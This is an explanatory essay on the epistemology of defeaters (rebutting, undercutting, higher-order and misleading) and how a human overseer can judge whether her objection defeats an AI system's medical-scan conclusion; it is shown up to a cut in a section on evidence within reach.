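# When an overseer's objection should overturn an AI system's conclusion

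## What it means for an objection to defeat a conclusion

In epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief, an objection defeats a conclusion when it removes or reduces the conclusion's support. The idea is useful wherever one party checks another's conclusions, an arrangement that has become common with the spread of AI systems. A system produces a diagnosis, a credit score or a fraud alert, and a person, the overseer, checks the output and can set it aside. The problem is to tell which objections defeat the output, since anything the overseer puts forward against it counts as an objection, whether good or bad.

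Consider a system that reads chest scans. It reports that one patient's scan shows a malignant nodule, a small cancerous lump in the lung. The overseer is a radiologist, and she might object in any of these ways:

- (a) "I read it as benign."
- (b) "The biopsy was negative."
- (c) "The scanner was miscalibrated this morning."
- (d) "An audit found this version of the system unreliable on scans from this hospital."

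The overseer's own reading and the biopsy are both evidence about the lump itself. Nobody could learn from the scanner fault or the audit whether this patient has cancer. Yet the fault or the audit might be a better reason to stop relying on the report than a plain disagreement about the image, because of the kind of support the report had to begin with.

### How a new fact can remove a conclusion

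In deductive reasoning, if the premises are true, the conclusion has to be true. Suppose the hospital's protocol requires follow-up for every nodule wider than 8 mm, and this nodule is 11 mm wide. Then the protocol requires follow-up for this nodule, and anyone who denies that has to deny the protocol or the measurement.

The argument for malignancy is looser. Nodules with ragged edges are usually malignant, and this one has ragged edges, so it is malignant. An overseer can accept both premises and still drop the conclusion if the biopsy comes back benign. Such reasoning is defeasible, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* defines as rationally compelling but not deductively valid. The premises support the conclusion, but they could be true and the conclusion false. The philosopher John Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning* gives the example of someone who has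 seen many white swans and concludes that all swans are white. On meeting a black swan in Australia, that person must give up the conclusion but can keep the premises, because every swan seen earlier is still white.

Logicians call deduction monotonic and defeasible reasoning nonmonotonic. In *Defeasibility in Law*, Sartor defines reasoning as monotonic if whatever follows from a set of premises S1 also follows from any set S2 that contains all of S1 (S1 ⊆ S2). In defeasible reasoning, a conclusion that follows from S1 may no longer follow when premises are added.

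Support for a conclusion is relative to what is known at the time, so it can be real even if one more fact later removes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains this in its account of defeasible consequence. A conclusion follows deductively when it holds in every possible situation in which the premises hold. Adding a premise only rules out some of those situations, so the conclusion still holds in the rest. A conclusion follows defeasibly when it holds in the most normal of those situations (or, on another version, in nearly all of them), and an added premise can rule out exactly the normal ones. Suppose an AI system concludes that a nodule is malignant because it looks ragged on a scan, and the overseer then learns that the scanner was miscalibrated. In the normal situations where a scan shows a ragged nodule, the scanner works and the nodule is malignant. The miscalibration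 rules those situations out. In the ones that remain, the scanner is faulty and the ragged edge may be an artefact.

### Where the idea comes from

The vocabulary of defeat comes from law. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart took the word "defeasible" from property law and applied it to contracts. An offer, an acceptance and consideration (something of value given in exchange) normally make a contract, but fraud or the incapacity of one party can still undo it. This mattered to Hart in practice because a judge has to decide on an incomplete set of facts, the ones the two parties chose to put forward.

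Hart's 1949 essay, "The Ascription of Responsibility and Rights", was poorly received. Peter Geach attacked its main thesis, about what people do when they say that someone performed an action, and *Geach and Ascriptivism* (Duarte d'Almeida, 2016) reviews the dispute. But Loui (1995), in *Hart's Critics on Defeasible Concepts and Ascriptivism*, reports that readers have uniformly found the discussion of defeasibility the most agreeable part of the essay, which he calls perhaps the first clear statement of the idea.

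Roderick Chisholm brought the term into epistemology in 1957. He argued that if something looks red to a person, she may presume that it is red until she learns that all the light in the room is red. In his general formula, evidence *e* may make a hypothesis *h* evident, while *e* together with a further fact *d* does not. The fact *d* need not cast doubt on *e*, since the thing does look red and the scan does show a ragged nodule.

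Pollock then turned this into a general theory of reasons and defeaters, in work that began in 1967. He sorted defeaters by whether they attack a conclusion or the step that leads to it. Artificial intelligence researchers arrived at the same idea in the early 1980s and called it "nonmonotonic logic". According to Pollock, they didn't know what the philosophers had written.

The legal cases are still useful to an overseer because courts have had to decide which side must prove whether an exception applies. Sartor discusses the case of Olga Monge, an American employee whose contract let either side end it for any reason or none. In 1974 the court left that rule in place but added an exception for dismissals motivated by bad faith, malice or retaliation. On the natural reading, the employee has to prove malice, so the employer does not have to prove its absence.

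An overseer who says only that the scanner might have been miscalibrated is like an employee who says only that her employer might have been malicious. Any scanner might be miscalibrated, so if the bare possibility were enough to defeat a conclusion, no scan would ever support one. The objection begins to count against the conclusion when there is some reason to think the scanner was miscalibrated.

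One could try to avoid defeasible rules by writing every exception into the rule as a condition. Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin suggested in 1971 that jurists do this for law, restating it as a set of axioms from which each decision follows by deduction. The rule for the scan would become "If the system reports malignancy, and the scanner is in order, and the system works on this hospital's scans, and so on, then the nodule is malignant." That list may be impossible to complete because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says of laws of nature, there are many exceptions that nobody has met yet and that nobody may be able to imagine. Sartor has a second complaint, which seems more serious for oversight. Defeasible rules give a provisional answer while the inquiry is still going on, whereas under the long rule the overseer could conclude nothing about the patient until she had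 checked every condition.

Most people seem to handle "unless" without training in logic. Sartor describes experiments that Gazzo Castañeda and Knauff published in 2016, in which participants were told that whoever kills a person should be punished for manslaughter, and that Bert killed a person. Most concluded that Bert should be punished, then withdrew the conclusion when they heard that a psychological disorder had left him unable to control his actions. Lawyers were better than laypeople at withdrawing it when the law recognised the exception, because they knew more exactly which exceptions count. Expertise plausibly helps an overseer judge which objections count in the same way. A radiologist, for example, knows that calibration matters to a scan.

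### Two inferences, one conclusion

The support for a conclusion can include more than one inference. In the scan case, two inferences lead to the same conclusion, and an objection can invalidate one without affecting the other.

One inference is the system's own, from features of the image to the conclusion that the nodule is malignant. "Inference" is a loose word for how a neural network turns pixels into a score. The argument here depends on whether the features that drive the score are good evidence of cancer, not on whether the network reasons as a radiologist does.

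The overseer makes the other inference: the system reports that the nodule is malignant, so it is malignant. This is reasoning from testimony. In Pollock's example, an ornithologist named Herbert says that not all swans are white. Someone who believes him would normally give Herbert's word as the reason, but the full argument also includes the premises that Herbert is an ornithologist and that ornithologists are reliable about birds. Pollock calls the underlying pattern the statistical syllogism: this is an A, and the probability of an A being a B is high, so (defeasibly) this is a B. For the overseer, A is "a nodule that this system reports as malignant", B is "a malignant nodule", and the premise about probability usually goes unstated.

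The audit can undermine that unspoken premise without showing that the system is bad overall. The textbook *An Introduction to the Theory of Knowledge* describes a party where most of the people in the room are Democrats. John is in the room, which is evidence that he is a Democrat. But he is standing on the right side of the room, where Democrats are a minority. It is still true that most people in the room are Democrats, but this no longer supports the conclusion that John is one. Likewise, the system may have an excellent record across a hundred hospitals, but this patient's scan belongs to a group on which the system is unreliable, so the overall record no longer supports its conclusion about this patient.

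However, the audit does not undermine the inference from ragged edges to malignancy. If the overseer sees the ragged edge in the image herself, she has a reason to conclude that the nodule is malignant that does not depend on the system's report. On Pollock's account, a conclusion remains undefeated as long as at least one undefeated argument supports it. So the audit can defeat her inference from the report and still leave the conclusion undefeated, because the image supports it.

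An objection can refute a system's explanation and still leave some reason to believe its conclusion. Suppose a system reports a malignancy and marks the patch of the image that drove its output, but the overseer recognises the patch as the shadow of a rib, which is no sign of cancer. The system reached its conclusion on bad grounds for this scan. If it has a long record of being right about such patients, its report is still some evidence of malignancy, much as a colleague's hunches can deserve attention when the explanations for them do not. The strength of that evidence depends on whether the system's reports with visibly bad grounds have been wrong more often than its other reports, which the overseer can't learn just by refuting the explanation.

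The scanner fault breaks the step from image to tumour, and it usually defeats the overseer's inference too, since the system's record comes from scans made by working machines. If its testers had included scans from miscalibrated machines and the system had done well on them, the report would still count as evidence. Both inferences also depend on an assumption of stability. Pollock illustrates it with someone who reads 2:45 on one clock tower, turns, reads 2:45 on another, and says that the clocks agree. She has assumed that the first clock did not leap ahead while she was turning. The assumption is reasonable, and almost nobody notices making it. Similarly, a scanner that was in order yesterday is presumably in order today, and a system that read scans well last month presumably still does, until somebody learns of a fault this morning or an update last week.

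The biopsy is different because it counts directly against the conclusion without weakening either of the steps that led to it. The overseer's own reading also counts directly against the conclusion, but it is weaker evidence because she is drawing on the same image as the system. Her reading contradicts the report, but that alone does not settle which of the two to reject.

### Justified, true, and fit to act on

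An overseer's objection raises three questions that people tend to answer as one: whether the conclusion is still justified, whether it is true, and whether anyone should act on the output. The answers can differ because justification depends on the available evidence, truth depends on what is in the patient's lung, and whether to act also depends on how much harm each possible mistake would do.

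The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a belief with a defeater loses its justification, or some of it, even if the belief is true. The nodule can be malignant even if the scanner is miscalibrated. Pollock makes the same point with Herbert. If a reliable friend warns that Herbert is incompetent, the listener should stop relying on Herbert, even though he might have been right about the swans by accident. An overseer who has established the scanner fault can therefore conclude that the scan doesn't show whether the nodule is malignant, but not that the nodule is benign. Writing "benign" in the patient's notes would be a new mistake, with no better support than the one she caught.

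Hindsight misleads in a similar way. Suppose the overseer had said "benign" on a whim, and the nodule later turned out to be benign. Her objection gave nobody a reason to abandon the report when she made it, so a hospital that scored its overseers purely by outcomes would wrongly credit her with defeating the report's conclusion. Conversely, an overseer who raised a documented scanner fault made a good objection even if the nodule proved malignant.

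The right action also depends on how much harm each possible mistake would do, so it may not match either of the other answers. If the scanner fault defeats the report, the report no longer justifies the belief that there is a cancer, but it may still be a good enough reason to look. The sensible course is probably to scan the patient again within days, because a missed cancer is far worse than a wasted appointment. If the report is undefeated, a surgeon may still refuse to remove part of a lung on the strength of one scan, since nobody can undo the operation. Both decisions are made without certainty about the nodule. Hart's judge likewise has to rule on the facts the parties brought, and the ruling takes effect even if it later proves mistaken about what happened.

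The questions can also have different answers because of an overseer's authority. She may have the power, and under some laws the duty, to set an output aside even when she has not shown that anything is wrong with it. If she uses that power on the scan, the report stops guiding the patient's treatment, but the evidence for malignancy is as strong as before.

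## Sorting the objection: contradiction, counter-evidence and attacks on the reasoning

An overseer can stop a hospital from acting on a report by using her authority alone, but to weaken the evidence behind the report she needs a defeater. Pollock defined what counts as a defeater, and the mature version of his definitions appears in a 1999 textbook he wrote with Joseph Cruz. *Undercutting Defeat* (McGrath, 2021) sets out these definitions in full.

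They concern states of mind, such as beliefs and experiences. A state M is a reason for someone to believe Q if it is logically possible for her to become justified in believing Q on the basis of M. Given a reason of that sort:

- A *defeater* is a second state, N, that she could be in at the same time, such that M and N together are not a reason to believe Q.
- A *rebutting defeater* is a defeater that is also a reason to believe that Q is false.
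- An *undercutting defeater* is a defeater that is also a reason "to doubt or deny that P would not be true unless Q were true". Here M is the belief that P. Where M is an experience, the claim to doubt or deny is that she would not be in state M unless Q were true.

Pollock's factory example, retold in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, makes the double negative in the last definition easier to follow. A visitor sees widgets on an assembly line that look red, so she concludes that they are red. The superintendent then tells her that red lights are shining on the line to reveal hairline cracks that the naked eye would miss. In daylight, the widgets would not look red unless they were red. Under these lights, they might look red whatever their colour, so his remark is a reason to deny that they would not look red unless they were. She no longer has a reason to think the widgets are red,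 but she has no reason to think they are some other colour. If he had told her "Those are the white ones", he would have given her a rebutting defeater.

Pollock and Cruz also define an undercutting defeater more briefly, as a reason to think that P does not guarantee Q in the circumstances. "Guarantee" is a strong word for defeasible reasoning, since a ragged edge does not guarantee cancer even on a good scanner. McGrath uses "guarantee" interchangeably with "support", which seems the sensible reading.

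These definitions make defeat all or nothing, which is awkward in a hospital, where most objections weaken a report without destroying it. In *The Structure of Defeat*, Graham and Lyons offer simpler definitions that allow for degrees of defeat. On their account, a rebutting defeater is any reason to believe that the conclusion is false, an undercutting defeater is any reason to believe that one's reasons for the conclusion are inadequate, and anything of either kind is a defeater. The degree of defeat then depends on the strength of the reason.

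### The four objections to the scan

The negative biopsy, objection (b), is a rebutting defeater because it is direct evidence against the conclusion. It may also be an undercutting defeater. Moretti and Piazza, in *Defeaters in current epistemology*, report James Pryor's argument that strong evidence against a conclusion leaves the evidence for it in need of explanation. If the nodule is benign, there must be some other reason the scan looked as it did. Often the best available explanation is that such evidence is unreliable in this context. So a convincing biopsy also gives the overseer some reason to distrust ragged edges as a sign of malignancy, or to distrust this system's reports, in patients like this one.

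Objection (c), the miscalibrated scanner, is an undercutting defeater because it attacks the inference from the image to a tumour. But background knowledge can turn an undercutting defeater into a rebutting one. DiPaolo (2016), in *Higher-Order Defeat Is Object-Independent*, imagines someone who sees a red-looking wall, learns that a red light is shining on it, and already knows for certain that the wall is red only when no red light is on it. For her, learning about the light also proves that the wall isn't red. An overseer should therefore classify an objection by what it shows given everything else she knows, and the classification may change as her knowledge changes.

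The audit, objection (d), bears differently on the two inferences that lead to the conclusion. It undercuts the overseer's inference from the report in the way that news about a source undercuts a newspaper story. In McGrath's example, a reader believes a Buzzfeed report that an official induced someone to lie under oath. She then learns that the reporters relied on one anonymous source with a personal interest in the matter. The official may well have done it, but the story no longer gives her good reason to think so. (If the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* had each reported that he did no such thing, she would have had a rebutting defeater.)

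For the system's own inference from the image to the conclusion, the audit is higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how a reasoner's evidence relates to its conclusions. DiPaolo defines higher-order defeat as the loss of justification for a belief on receiving evidence that the belief came from a flawed process, such as a malfunction or a flaw in reasoning, and not from a proper assessment of the evidence. We can apply this definition to a neural network without settling whether it has beliefs to justify, by asking whether its output reflects the evidence in the image.

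DiPaolo observes that whether higher-order defeat calls for a change of mind doesn't depend on which conclusion the reasoner reached. In his example, a pilot has concluded that she has enough fuel when air traffic control warns her that lack of oxygen has probably distorted her reasoning. She should reconsider, just as she should if she had concluded that she was short of fuel. The red light on the wall, by contrast, counts only against the belief that the wall is red. Similarly, a scanner fault that roughens outlines counts against a report of malignancy but not against a report that the nodule is benign. The audit counts against both, so an overseer who considers it only when the system disagrees with her is misusing it.

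Some attacks on the reasoning do depend on what the system concluded. If the auditors found that the system raises too many false alarms but rarely misses a cancer, their finding counts against "malignant" and in favour of "benign". DiPaolo claims only that standard cases of higher-order defeat don't depend on the conclusion, and allows that non-standard ones may.

The classification also affects what to do next. If the scanner was faulty, the hospital needs a new scan, which the same system can read, since it may have read the faulty image correctly. If an audit found the system unreliable, the hospital can keep the scan but needs a different reader.

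The remaining objection is (a), "I read it as benign." An experienced radiologist's reading is a reason to think the nodule is benign, so it rebuts the system's conclusion, at least in Graham and Lyons's graded sense. The objection also resembles DiPaolo's other standard case of higher-order defeat. Dale and Donna respect each other equally as judges of the weather and have studied the same data. Dale concludes that it will stay dry, then learns that Donna expects rain. Her opinion suggests that one of them has misread the data, though it adds nothing to the data itself, and Dale has no independent reason to think the mistake is hers. The radiologist and the system have likewise read the same image and disagreed.

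Philosophers differ over what Dale should do. Moretti and Piazza describe a conciliatory camp, which holds that he should become less confident, and a steadfast camp, which holds that he needn't. The conciliatory answer seems more natural when two readers disagree about a scan and nobody can say which of them made the mistake. But the case assumes that the two are equally good, and a radiologist and a neural network may have quite different strengths. If the radiologist disagrees without giving a reason, the weight of her objection depends on how her record on such scans compares with the system's. If she can point to the feature that the system misread, others can examine it themselves and don't have to rely on her record.

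### Why contradiction is neither enough nor required

"Benign" contradicts "malignant", because the nodule can't be both. But this contradiction alone doesn't give the radiologist's objection its force, because contradiction is symmetrical. If it were enough to defeat the system's report, it would also be enough to defeat her objection, and neither side could correct the other.

A contradicting claim may also have too little evidence behind it. If a visitor glances at the screen and says "looks fine to me", he contradicts the report as directly as the biopsy does, but the report is about as credible as it was before.

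Contradiction matters when both sides have support. In *Justification and Defeat*, Pollock (1994) imagines two equally reliable friends. Smith says that it is raining, and Jones says not to believe Smith because it is sunny. Pollock argues that, with nothing else to go on, one should believe neither. AI researchers had called a reasoner "skeptical" if it withheld belief in such cases and "credulous" if it picked a side at random, and some thought the choice a matter of taste. Pollock thought credulous reasoners were "just wrong". Under his principle of collective defeat, when conclusions defeat one another and nothing outside the group breaks the tie, all of them are defeated.

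So an overseer whose reading is exactly as good as the system's can defeat the report, but she is then not justified in concluding "benign" either. The evidence behind her claim defeated the report, and if she had had twice as much of it, her claim would have survived.

Pollock's opponents replied that someone who has to act can't stay undecided forever. He agreed that someone choosing between two equally good picnic sites should just pick one. But he pointed out that if the evidence for two diseases is tied, treating the wrong one might do more harm than treating neither. A doctor who picked a diagnosis at random and then regarded it as established couldn't tell whether her choice was harmless, like the choice of picnic site, or dangerous. She should acknowledge the tie first and then decide what to do about it, which for a suspicious scan will usually mean collecting more evidence.

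An objection can defeat the justification for a conclusion without contradicting the conclusion. Melis (2016), in *Undermining Defeat and Propositional Justification*, describes someone who has what looks like a proof of a theorem until a logician tells her that it contains a mistake. The logician hasn't denied the theorem, which may well be true, but a proof with a mistake in it isn't a reason to believe the theorem.

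It can be right to accept both an undercutting defeater and the conclusion it targets. Sturgeon's *Undercutting Defeat & Edgington's Burglar* describes a pollster who asks 1,000 Texans how they will vote. Eighty-seven per cent say Republican, and she concludes that roughly 87 per cent of Texans will vote Republican. Then she learns that the respondents chose their answers by flipping coins, which makes her survey worthless as evidence. (In practice, 1,000 fair coins would almost never give 87 per cent, but this doesn't affect the point.) If a second, sound survey also gives 87 per cent, she should believe the figure and still regard the first survey as worthless. She could not rationally do both if the two claims contradicted each other.

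On Pollock's definition, an undercutting defeater contradicts the assumption that the evidence supports the conclusion. This helps explain why undercutting works, because, as McGrath notes, there is something incoherent about saying "P, so Q, but P does not support Q." But the assumption is a different claim from the conclusion, and in practice nobody may have written it down. Suppose a hospital installs software that compares the system's reports with the rest of the patient's record and flags any inconsistency. It would flag the negative biopsy but miss the scanner fault, because a maintenance log that records bad calibration is consistent with the patient having cancer. To detect the fault, the software would also need a list of the assumptions on which each report depends.

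### When the system's real reasons are hidden

Sturgeon's objection to Pollock's account of undercutting matters for AI systems because it concerns reasoners who are wrong about their own reasons. In one of his examples, a worker sorts objects on a conveyor belt into two varieties. She thinks she tells them apart by sight, but she does it entirely by smell. Someone she trusts then tells her that her nose is blocked and that she is prone to hallucinated smells. By Pollock's definition this undercuts her judgements, since it gives her a reason to deny that an object would smell as it does only if it were of the variety she takes it for. But she thinks smell has nothing to do with it, so she carries on sorting, and Sturgeon considers her perfectly rational to do so.

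Sturgeon concludes that doubts about a source undercut a person's belief only if the person also believes that it is based on that source. This second belief needn't be correct. Persuading the worker that her eyes were unreliable would have undercut her judgements, even though she never used her eyes to make them. Rebutting defeaters don't require a second belief of this kind, so in his view the two kinds of defeater work in fundamentally different ways.

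This may seem to demand a lot of self-knowledge. Sturgeon answers with an unpublished thought experiment by Dorothy Edgington about a burglar who will break into a house only if it has no alarm. Before he looks, his expectation that he will break in depends on whether there is an alarm. He looks, seems to see one, and updates his view. From then on, whether there really is an alarm makes no difference to his expectation, because it has already influenced him through what he saw. He can reason this way only if he has registered that his opinion about the alarm came from looking. Sturgeon suggests that people register such things so routinely that hardly anyone has noticed that they do.

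In *Pollock and Sturgeon on defeaters* (2018), Albert Casullo argues that Sturgeon has not shown Pollock's account to be wrong and that Sturgeon's own account fails. As Moretti and Piazza summarise his repair, a justified belief that a source is untrustworthy undercuts a conclusion if the person has some *reason* to believe that the conclusion is based on that source, whether or not she believes it. Casullo also denies that rebutting is different in kind from undercutting. If equally strong support for P and for not-P can defeat each other without the person believing that they are equally strong, he sees no reason to require an extra belief for undercutting.

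McGrath takes a position between Sturgeon's and Pollock's. He agrees with Sturgeon about beliefs that people form without inference, such as those that come straight from perception. He thinks nothing defeats these by breaking a link between reason and conclusion, and the closest thing is higher-order defeat, which is evidence that the belief has an unreliable basis. He sides with Pollock about inferences. On this view, the pollster needs no opinions about her own mind. Knowing about the coins gives her a reason to doubt that the answers support her conclusion, which is enough to make the inference a bad one. *Dualism about undercutting defeat* (2024) likewise argues that whether the extra belief is necessary depends on what is being defeated.

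Suppose a system explains its report of malignancy by citing the nodule's ragged edge, but the score actually came from the nodule's density. The overseer shows that the ragged edge is an artefact. On Pollock's account she hasn't defeated the system's inference, because its real reason was the density. Sturgeon's account applies only if we treat the printed explanation as the system's belief about the basis for its conclusion, which is a generous assumption. If we do, her objection succeeds. But if she had shown instead that the density readings were wrong, the conclusion would have survived, because the explanation didn't mention density. That is hard to accept for a machine, since it would let an AI system escape a sound objection merely because its account of its own reasons was false.

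Casullo's version handles the case better because it directs the overseer to her evidence about what the output depends on. The system's explanation is some evidence of that, but she could get better evidence by smoothing the edge in a copy of the image, running the system again and checking whether the score changes. For McGrath, the answer depends on whether the path from pixels to score is more like inference or more like seeing, and there is no agreed way to decide that for a neural network. If it is more like seeing, an objection about density defeats the output only together with evidence that the output rests on density. In practice this is much the same as Casullo's advice, since both make the strength of a criticism of one feature depend on the evidence that the system used that feature.

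The dispute matters much less for the overseer's own inference. She thinks the nodule is malignant because the system reported it, and she knows that this is why. The audit therefore undercuts her inference on Pollock's, Sturgeon's and Casullo's accounts. McGrath reaches the same result by arguing that believing what one is told is better understood as an inference, though some epistemologists treat it as more like perception. McGrath replies that if it were like perception, discovering that an informant is dishonest would count against a belief only by way of facts about the believer's own mind. Intuitively, it is enough to say that the informant could easily have said the same thing had it been false. An overseer can say that about a system that did badly in an audit without knowing anything about its internal workings.

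A system may also give no explanation at all. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a "no-reason defeater", the realisation that one has no reason for a belief of a kind that needs one. Its example is Johnny, who believes that he will turn into a zombie when he dies and, on reflection, can't say why. An overseer who asks "Why should anyone believe this?" makes a good objection if the system gives no explanation and nobody has ever tested it. An excellent record on such patients would answer that objection, even without an explanation.

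### Objections that supply a new reason

Some facts destroy the original reason for a conclusion but provide another. According to Moretti and Piazza, Jake Chandler called these justifying defeaters and used them as a counterexample to Pollock's general definition. Suppose the overseer finds that the ragged edge is a streak caused by a small metal clip and, to keep the example simple, that surgeons at this hospital leave such clips only beside tumours that a biopsy has already confirmed. The ragged edge isn't the outline of a tumour, so it no longer supports the system's conclusion, but the clip is a better reason to think the patient has cancer.

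On Pollock's definition, a fact defeats a reason only if the two together are no reason to believe the conclusion. Here the ragged edge and the clip together are an excellent reason to believe it. The discovery would therefore not count as a defeater, even though it plainly put an end to the original argument. Graham and Lyons's wording seems to avoid this problem, because on their account it is enough that the discovery gives the overseer a reason to think her original reasons inadequate.

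The overseer in this case is right about the edge but should still accept the conclusion. She shouldn't give the system credit for it, because the next patient with a streak on the scan may have no clip.

### Objecting to a proof

An AI system may also present its conclusion as a deduction, in which the premises entail the conclusion no matter what else we learn. An overseer can still object to a deduction in several ways.

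She can deny a premise, such as the 11 mm measurement that put the nodule over the protocol's 8 mm limit. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this separately from Pollock's two kinds. It gives the example of Mark, who believes that his computer has a hardware fault because his wife told him that Peter, an expert, said so. He then learns that it was John who said so, and John knows little about computers. Mark now knows that he never had an expert's word for the fault, but he has learned nothing to suggest that the hardware is sound, and an expert's word would still have been a good reason for his belief.

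She can also show that a step is invalid. Suppose the nodule is 7 mm wide and the system concludes from this that the protocol does not require follow-up. That doesn't follow, because the protocol may require follow-up of small nodules for another reason, such as a history of smoking. The argument looked like a deduction, but the system can't defend its conclusion by claiming that the premises entail it.

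Finally, she can produce evidence that whoever or whatever checked the proof is faulty. Andy, the pilot, is in this situation. DiPaolo gives her figures: a full tank lasts 20,000 miles, the tank is three-quarters full, Hawaii was 16,000 miles from where she took off, and she has flown 5,000. She has fuel for 15,000 miles and 11,000 to go, so her evidence entails that she has enough. Then she gets the warning about oxygen. Intuitively, she should no longer be confident, although every premise is true and the arithmetic is right. The warning makes it likely that she has made a mistake, which she couldn't detect from the inside, even though it doesn't make a shortage of fuel any more likely given those figures.

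Philosophers disagree about how this can be so. David Christensen holds that the warning takes away Andy's justification even though her evidence supports the conclusion as fully as ever. DiPaolo tentatively agrees that something other than evidence must be involved, and suggests that Andy has a reason to leave her state of belief whatever its content. Others, including Maria Lasonen-Aarnio, think it can be rational to keep a conclusion while believing that one ought not to hold it. An overseer doesn't have to settle this. If she learns of a bug in the program that checked a system's proof, she loses her assurance that the proof is sound, but she should keep the proof because it may still be correct. Another program without the bug can check it again, much as Andy can breathe some oxygen and redo her sums.

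Melis's logician shows how these objections can overlap. If she points to line 40 and explains why it doesn't follow from line 39, anyone competent can see the gap. But if she says only that there is a mistake somewhere, her listeners have to weigh her word against that of whoever checked the proof. So an overseer who can identify the faulty step should do so.

### A test for any objection

An overseer can put a few questions to an objection before she relies on it.

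1. What reason is there to believe the objection itself? If there is none, it has no force, however flatly it contradicts the conclusion.
2. Would it be a reason to reject the conclusion for someone who had never seen the system's report or the data behind it? If so, it rebuts, and she has to compare its strength with that of the evidence on the other side.
3. Could the system easily have produced the same report if the conclusion were false? If the objection is a reason to think so, it undercuts her inference from the report. She should then look for other support for the conclusion, including any that the objection itself provides.
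4. Would it count equally against the opposite report? If so, the trouble is probably with the system's handling of the data, and she needs a different reader more than she needs different data.

Take an objection that isn't among the original four: "The developers trained this system mostly on men, and the patient is a woman." The developers' documents confirm it, so the overseer has reason to believe it. A doctor who hadn't seen the scan would learn nothing about the nodule from this objection, so it doesn't rebut the system's conclusion. Whether it undercuts the overseer's inference from the report depends on how often the system is wrong about women, which she doesn't yet know. If the system does as well on women's scans as on men's, the objection fails. If it does much worse, the objection undercuts her inference, and would have done so even if the report had been "benign". She should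 ask for the error rates and, if nobody has measured them, send the scan to a second reader.

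## Whether a defeater must be recognised to count

At six in the morning a technician tests the hospital's scanner, finds that it makes outlines look rougher than they are, and records the size of the error in the maintenance log. At nine the system reports a malignant nodule and the radiologist accepts the report. She may not have opened the log, she may have read the entry without realising that the error was large enough to matter, or she may have understood the entry and accepted the report anyway.

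The fault is real in all three cases, and she continues to believe the patient has cancer. Philosophers disagree about when the fault defeats her conclusion, partly because some are asking whether she knows the nodule is malignant and others are asking whether she is justified in believing it.

### When nobody has noticed the fact

Philosophers traditionally defined knowledge as justified true belief. In 1963 Edmund Gettier showed that a justified belief can be true by luck. In one of his examples, someone with good evidence that Jones owns a Ford infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones has no Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. If nobody opens the log and the nodule happens to be malignant, the radiologist is right by the same kind of luck. She had every reason to trust the scanner, but the faulty image might have looked just as ragged if the nodule had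 been benign.

Keith Lehrer and Thomas Paxson proposed in 1969 that a person who relies on evidence has knowledge only if no true statement defeats her justification. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such a statement a propositional defeater, and it counts even if nobody is aware of it. The scanner fault stops the radiologist from knowing that the nodule is malignant, but she is still justified in believing it unless she learns of the fault.

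Saying which truths count as defeaters is the hard part. *Hauptli's Lecture Supplement on Lehrer & Paxson's "Knowledge"* (2013) sets out the definitions that Lehrer and Paxson tried. Under the simplest definition, a true statement *q* defeats the justification that evidence *p* gives for *h* if *p* and *q* together do not completely justify believing *h*.

Lehrer and Paxson's own example shows that the simple definition of a defeater is too broad. A professor sees a student he recognises, Tom Grabit, steal a library book. Elsewhere, Tom's mother says that Tom was away and that his twin brother John was in the library. There is no twin, and Mrs Grabit is a pathological liar. But it is true that she said it, and if the professor had heard her and known nothing else about her, he would no longer have been justified in blaming Tom. The simple definition therefore implies that he doesn't know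 Tom took the book. Lehrer and Paxson thought he does know this, because his justification never depended on what Mrs Grabit had or hadn't said.

Mrs Grabit's testimony is a misleading defeater, meaning a truth that would remove support for a conclusion if learned, but only because it suggests something false. Almost any conclusion has misleading defeaters somewhere, such as a forged letter or a confused witness. If their existence were enough to defeat a conclusion, Mrs Grabit could destroy the professor's knowledge by telling her lie in an empty room, and a clerical error by the technician could destroy the radiologist's.

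Lehrer and Paxson therefore required that the person be completely justified in believing the defeating statement to be false. They compared Tom's case with that of a teacher who believes that someone in his class owns a Ford, because he has excellent evidence that a student called Nogot does. Nogot doesn't own one, but another student does. The teacher's justification depends on his justified but false belief that Nogot owns a Ford, so the fact that Nogot doesn't own one defeats it. The professor had no such belief about what Mrs Grabit had said.

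This still let in some bad cases. Suppose the professor justifiably but wrongly believes that he was born in Miami. The statement "The professor was not born in Miami, and Mrs Grabit said that Tom was away" is true, but his belief about Miami justifies him in thinking it false. Learning it would damage his case against Tom, though only because of what Mrs Grabit said. To exclude such statements, Lehrer and Paxson added that the person must also be justified in believing false any consequence of *q* that would do the damage by itself. "Mrs Grabit said that Tom was away" is such a consequence, and the professor has no justification for denying it, so the combined statement doesn't count.

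Their definition gives the right answer for a real scanner fault. A radiologist who trusts a scan is normally justified in believing that the scanner works, so "The scanner exaggerates outlines" defeats her justification. But suppose the scanner is fine and the technician has mistakenly copied another machine's fault reading into its log. If the hospital normally announces faults at the morning meeting and announced none today, she is also justified in believing that the log records no fault. The definition then seems to count the false entry as a defeater, so she would lose her knowledge because of the technician's mistake.

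Two other proposals in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy handle this better. Peter Klein proposes that a genuine defeater must not presuppose, suggest or depend on a falsehood. Others, including Pollock, require that no further truth defeat the defeater. The false entry fails both tests because it suggests a fault that doesn't exist and because the truth about the copying mistake would cancel its effect.

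Once the radiologist reads the false entry, she has a reason to distrust the scan. Unless she also has a reason to distrust the entry, she is no longer justified in believing that the nodule is malignant. A misleading fact that is harmless while nobody knows of it can therefore defeat a justification once somebody learns of it.

She can't justify ignoring the log by arguing that she knows the nodule is malignant and that any evidence against this must therefore be misleading. Saul Kripke noticed that this argument would let anyone who knows something disregard all later evidence against it. She usually has to find out whether an objection is misleading, in this case by testing the scanner.

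### When the evidence was within reach

Failing to notice a fact is easier to excuse in some cases than in others. Gilbert Harman imagined a man who sees his friend Donald off to Italy for the summer. Donald arranges for letters to arrive with a San Francisco postmark, in which he claims to be there. The letters lie unopened in the man's pile of mail. The man correctly believes that Donald is in Italy, but one might hold that he doesn't *know* it, because contrary evidence, though misleading, is so close to hand.

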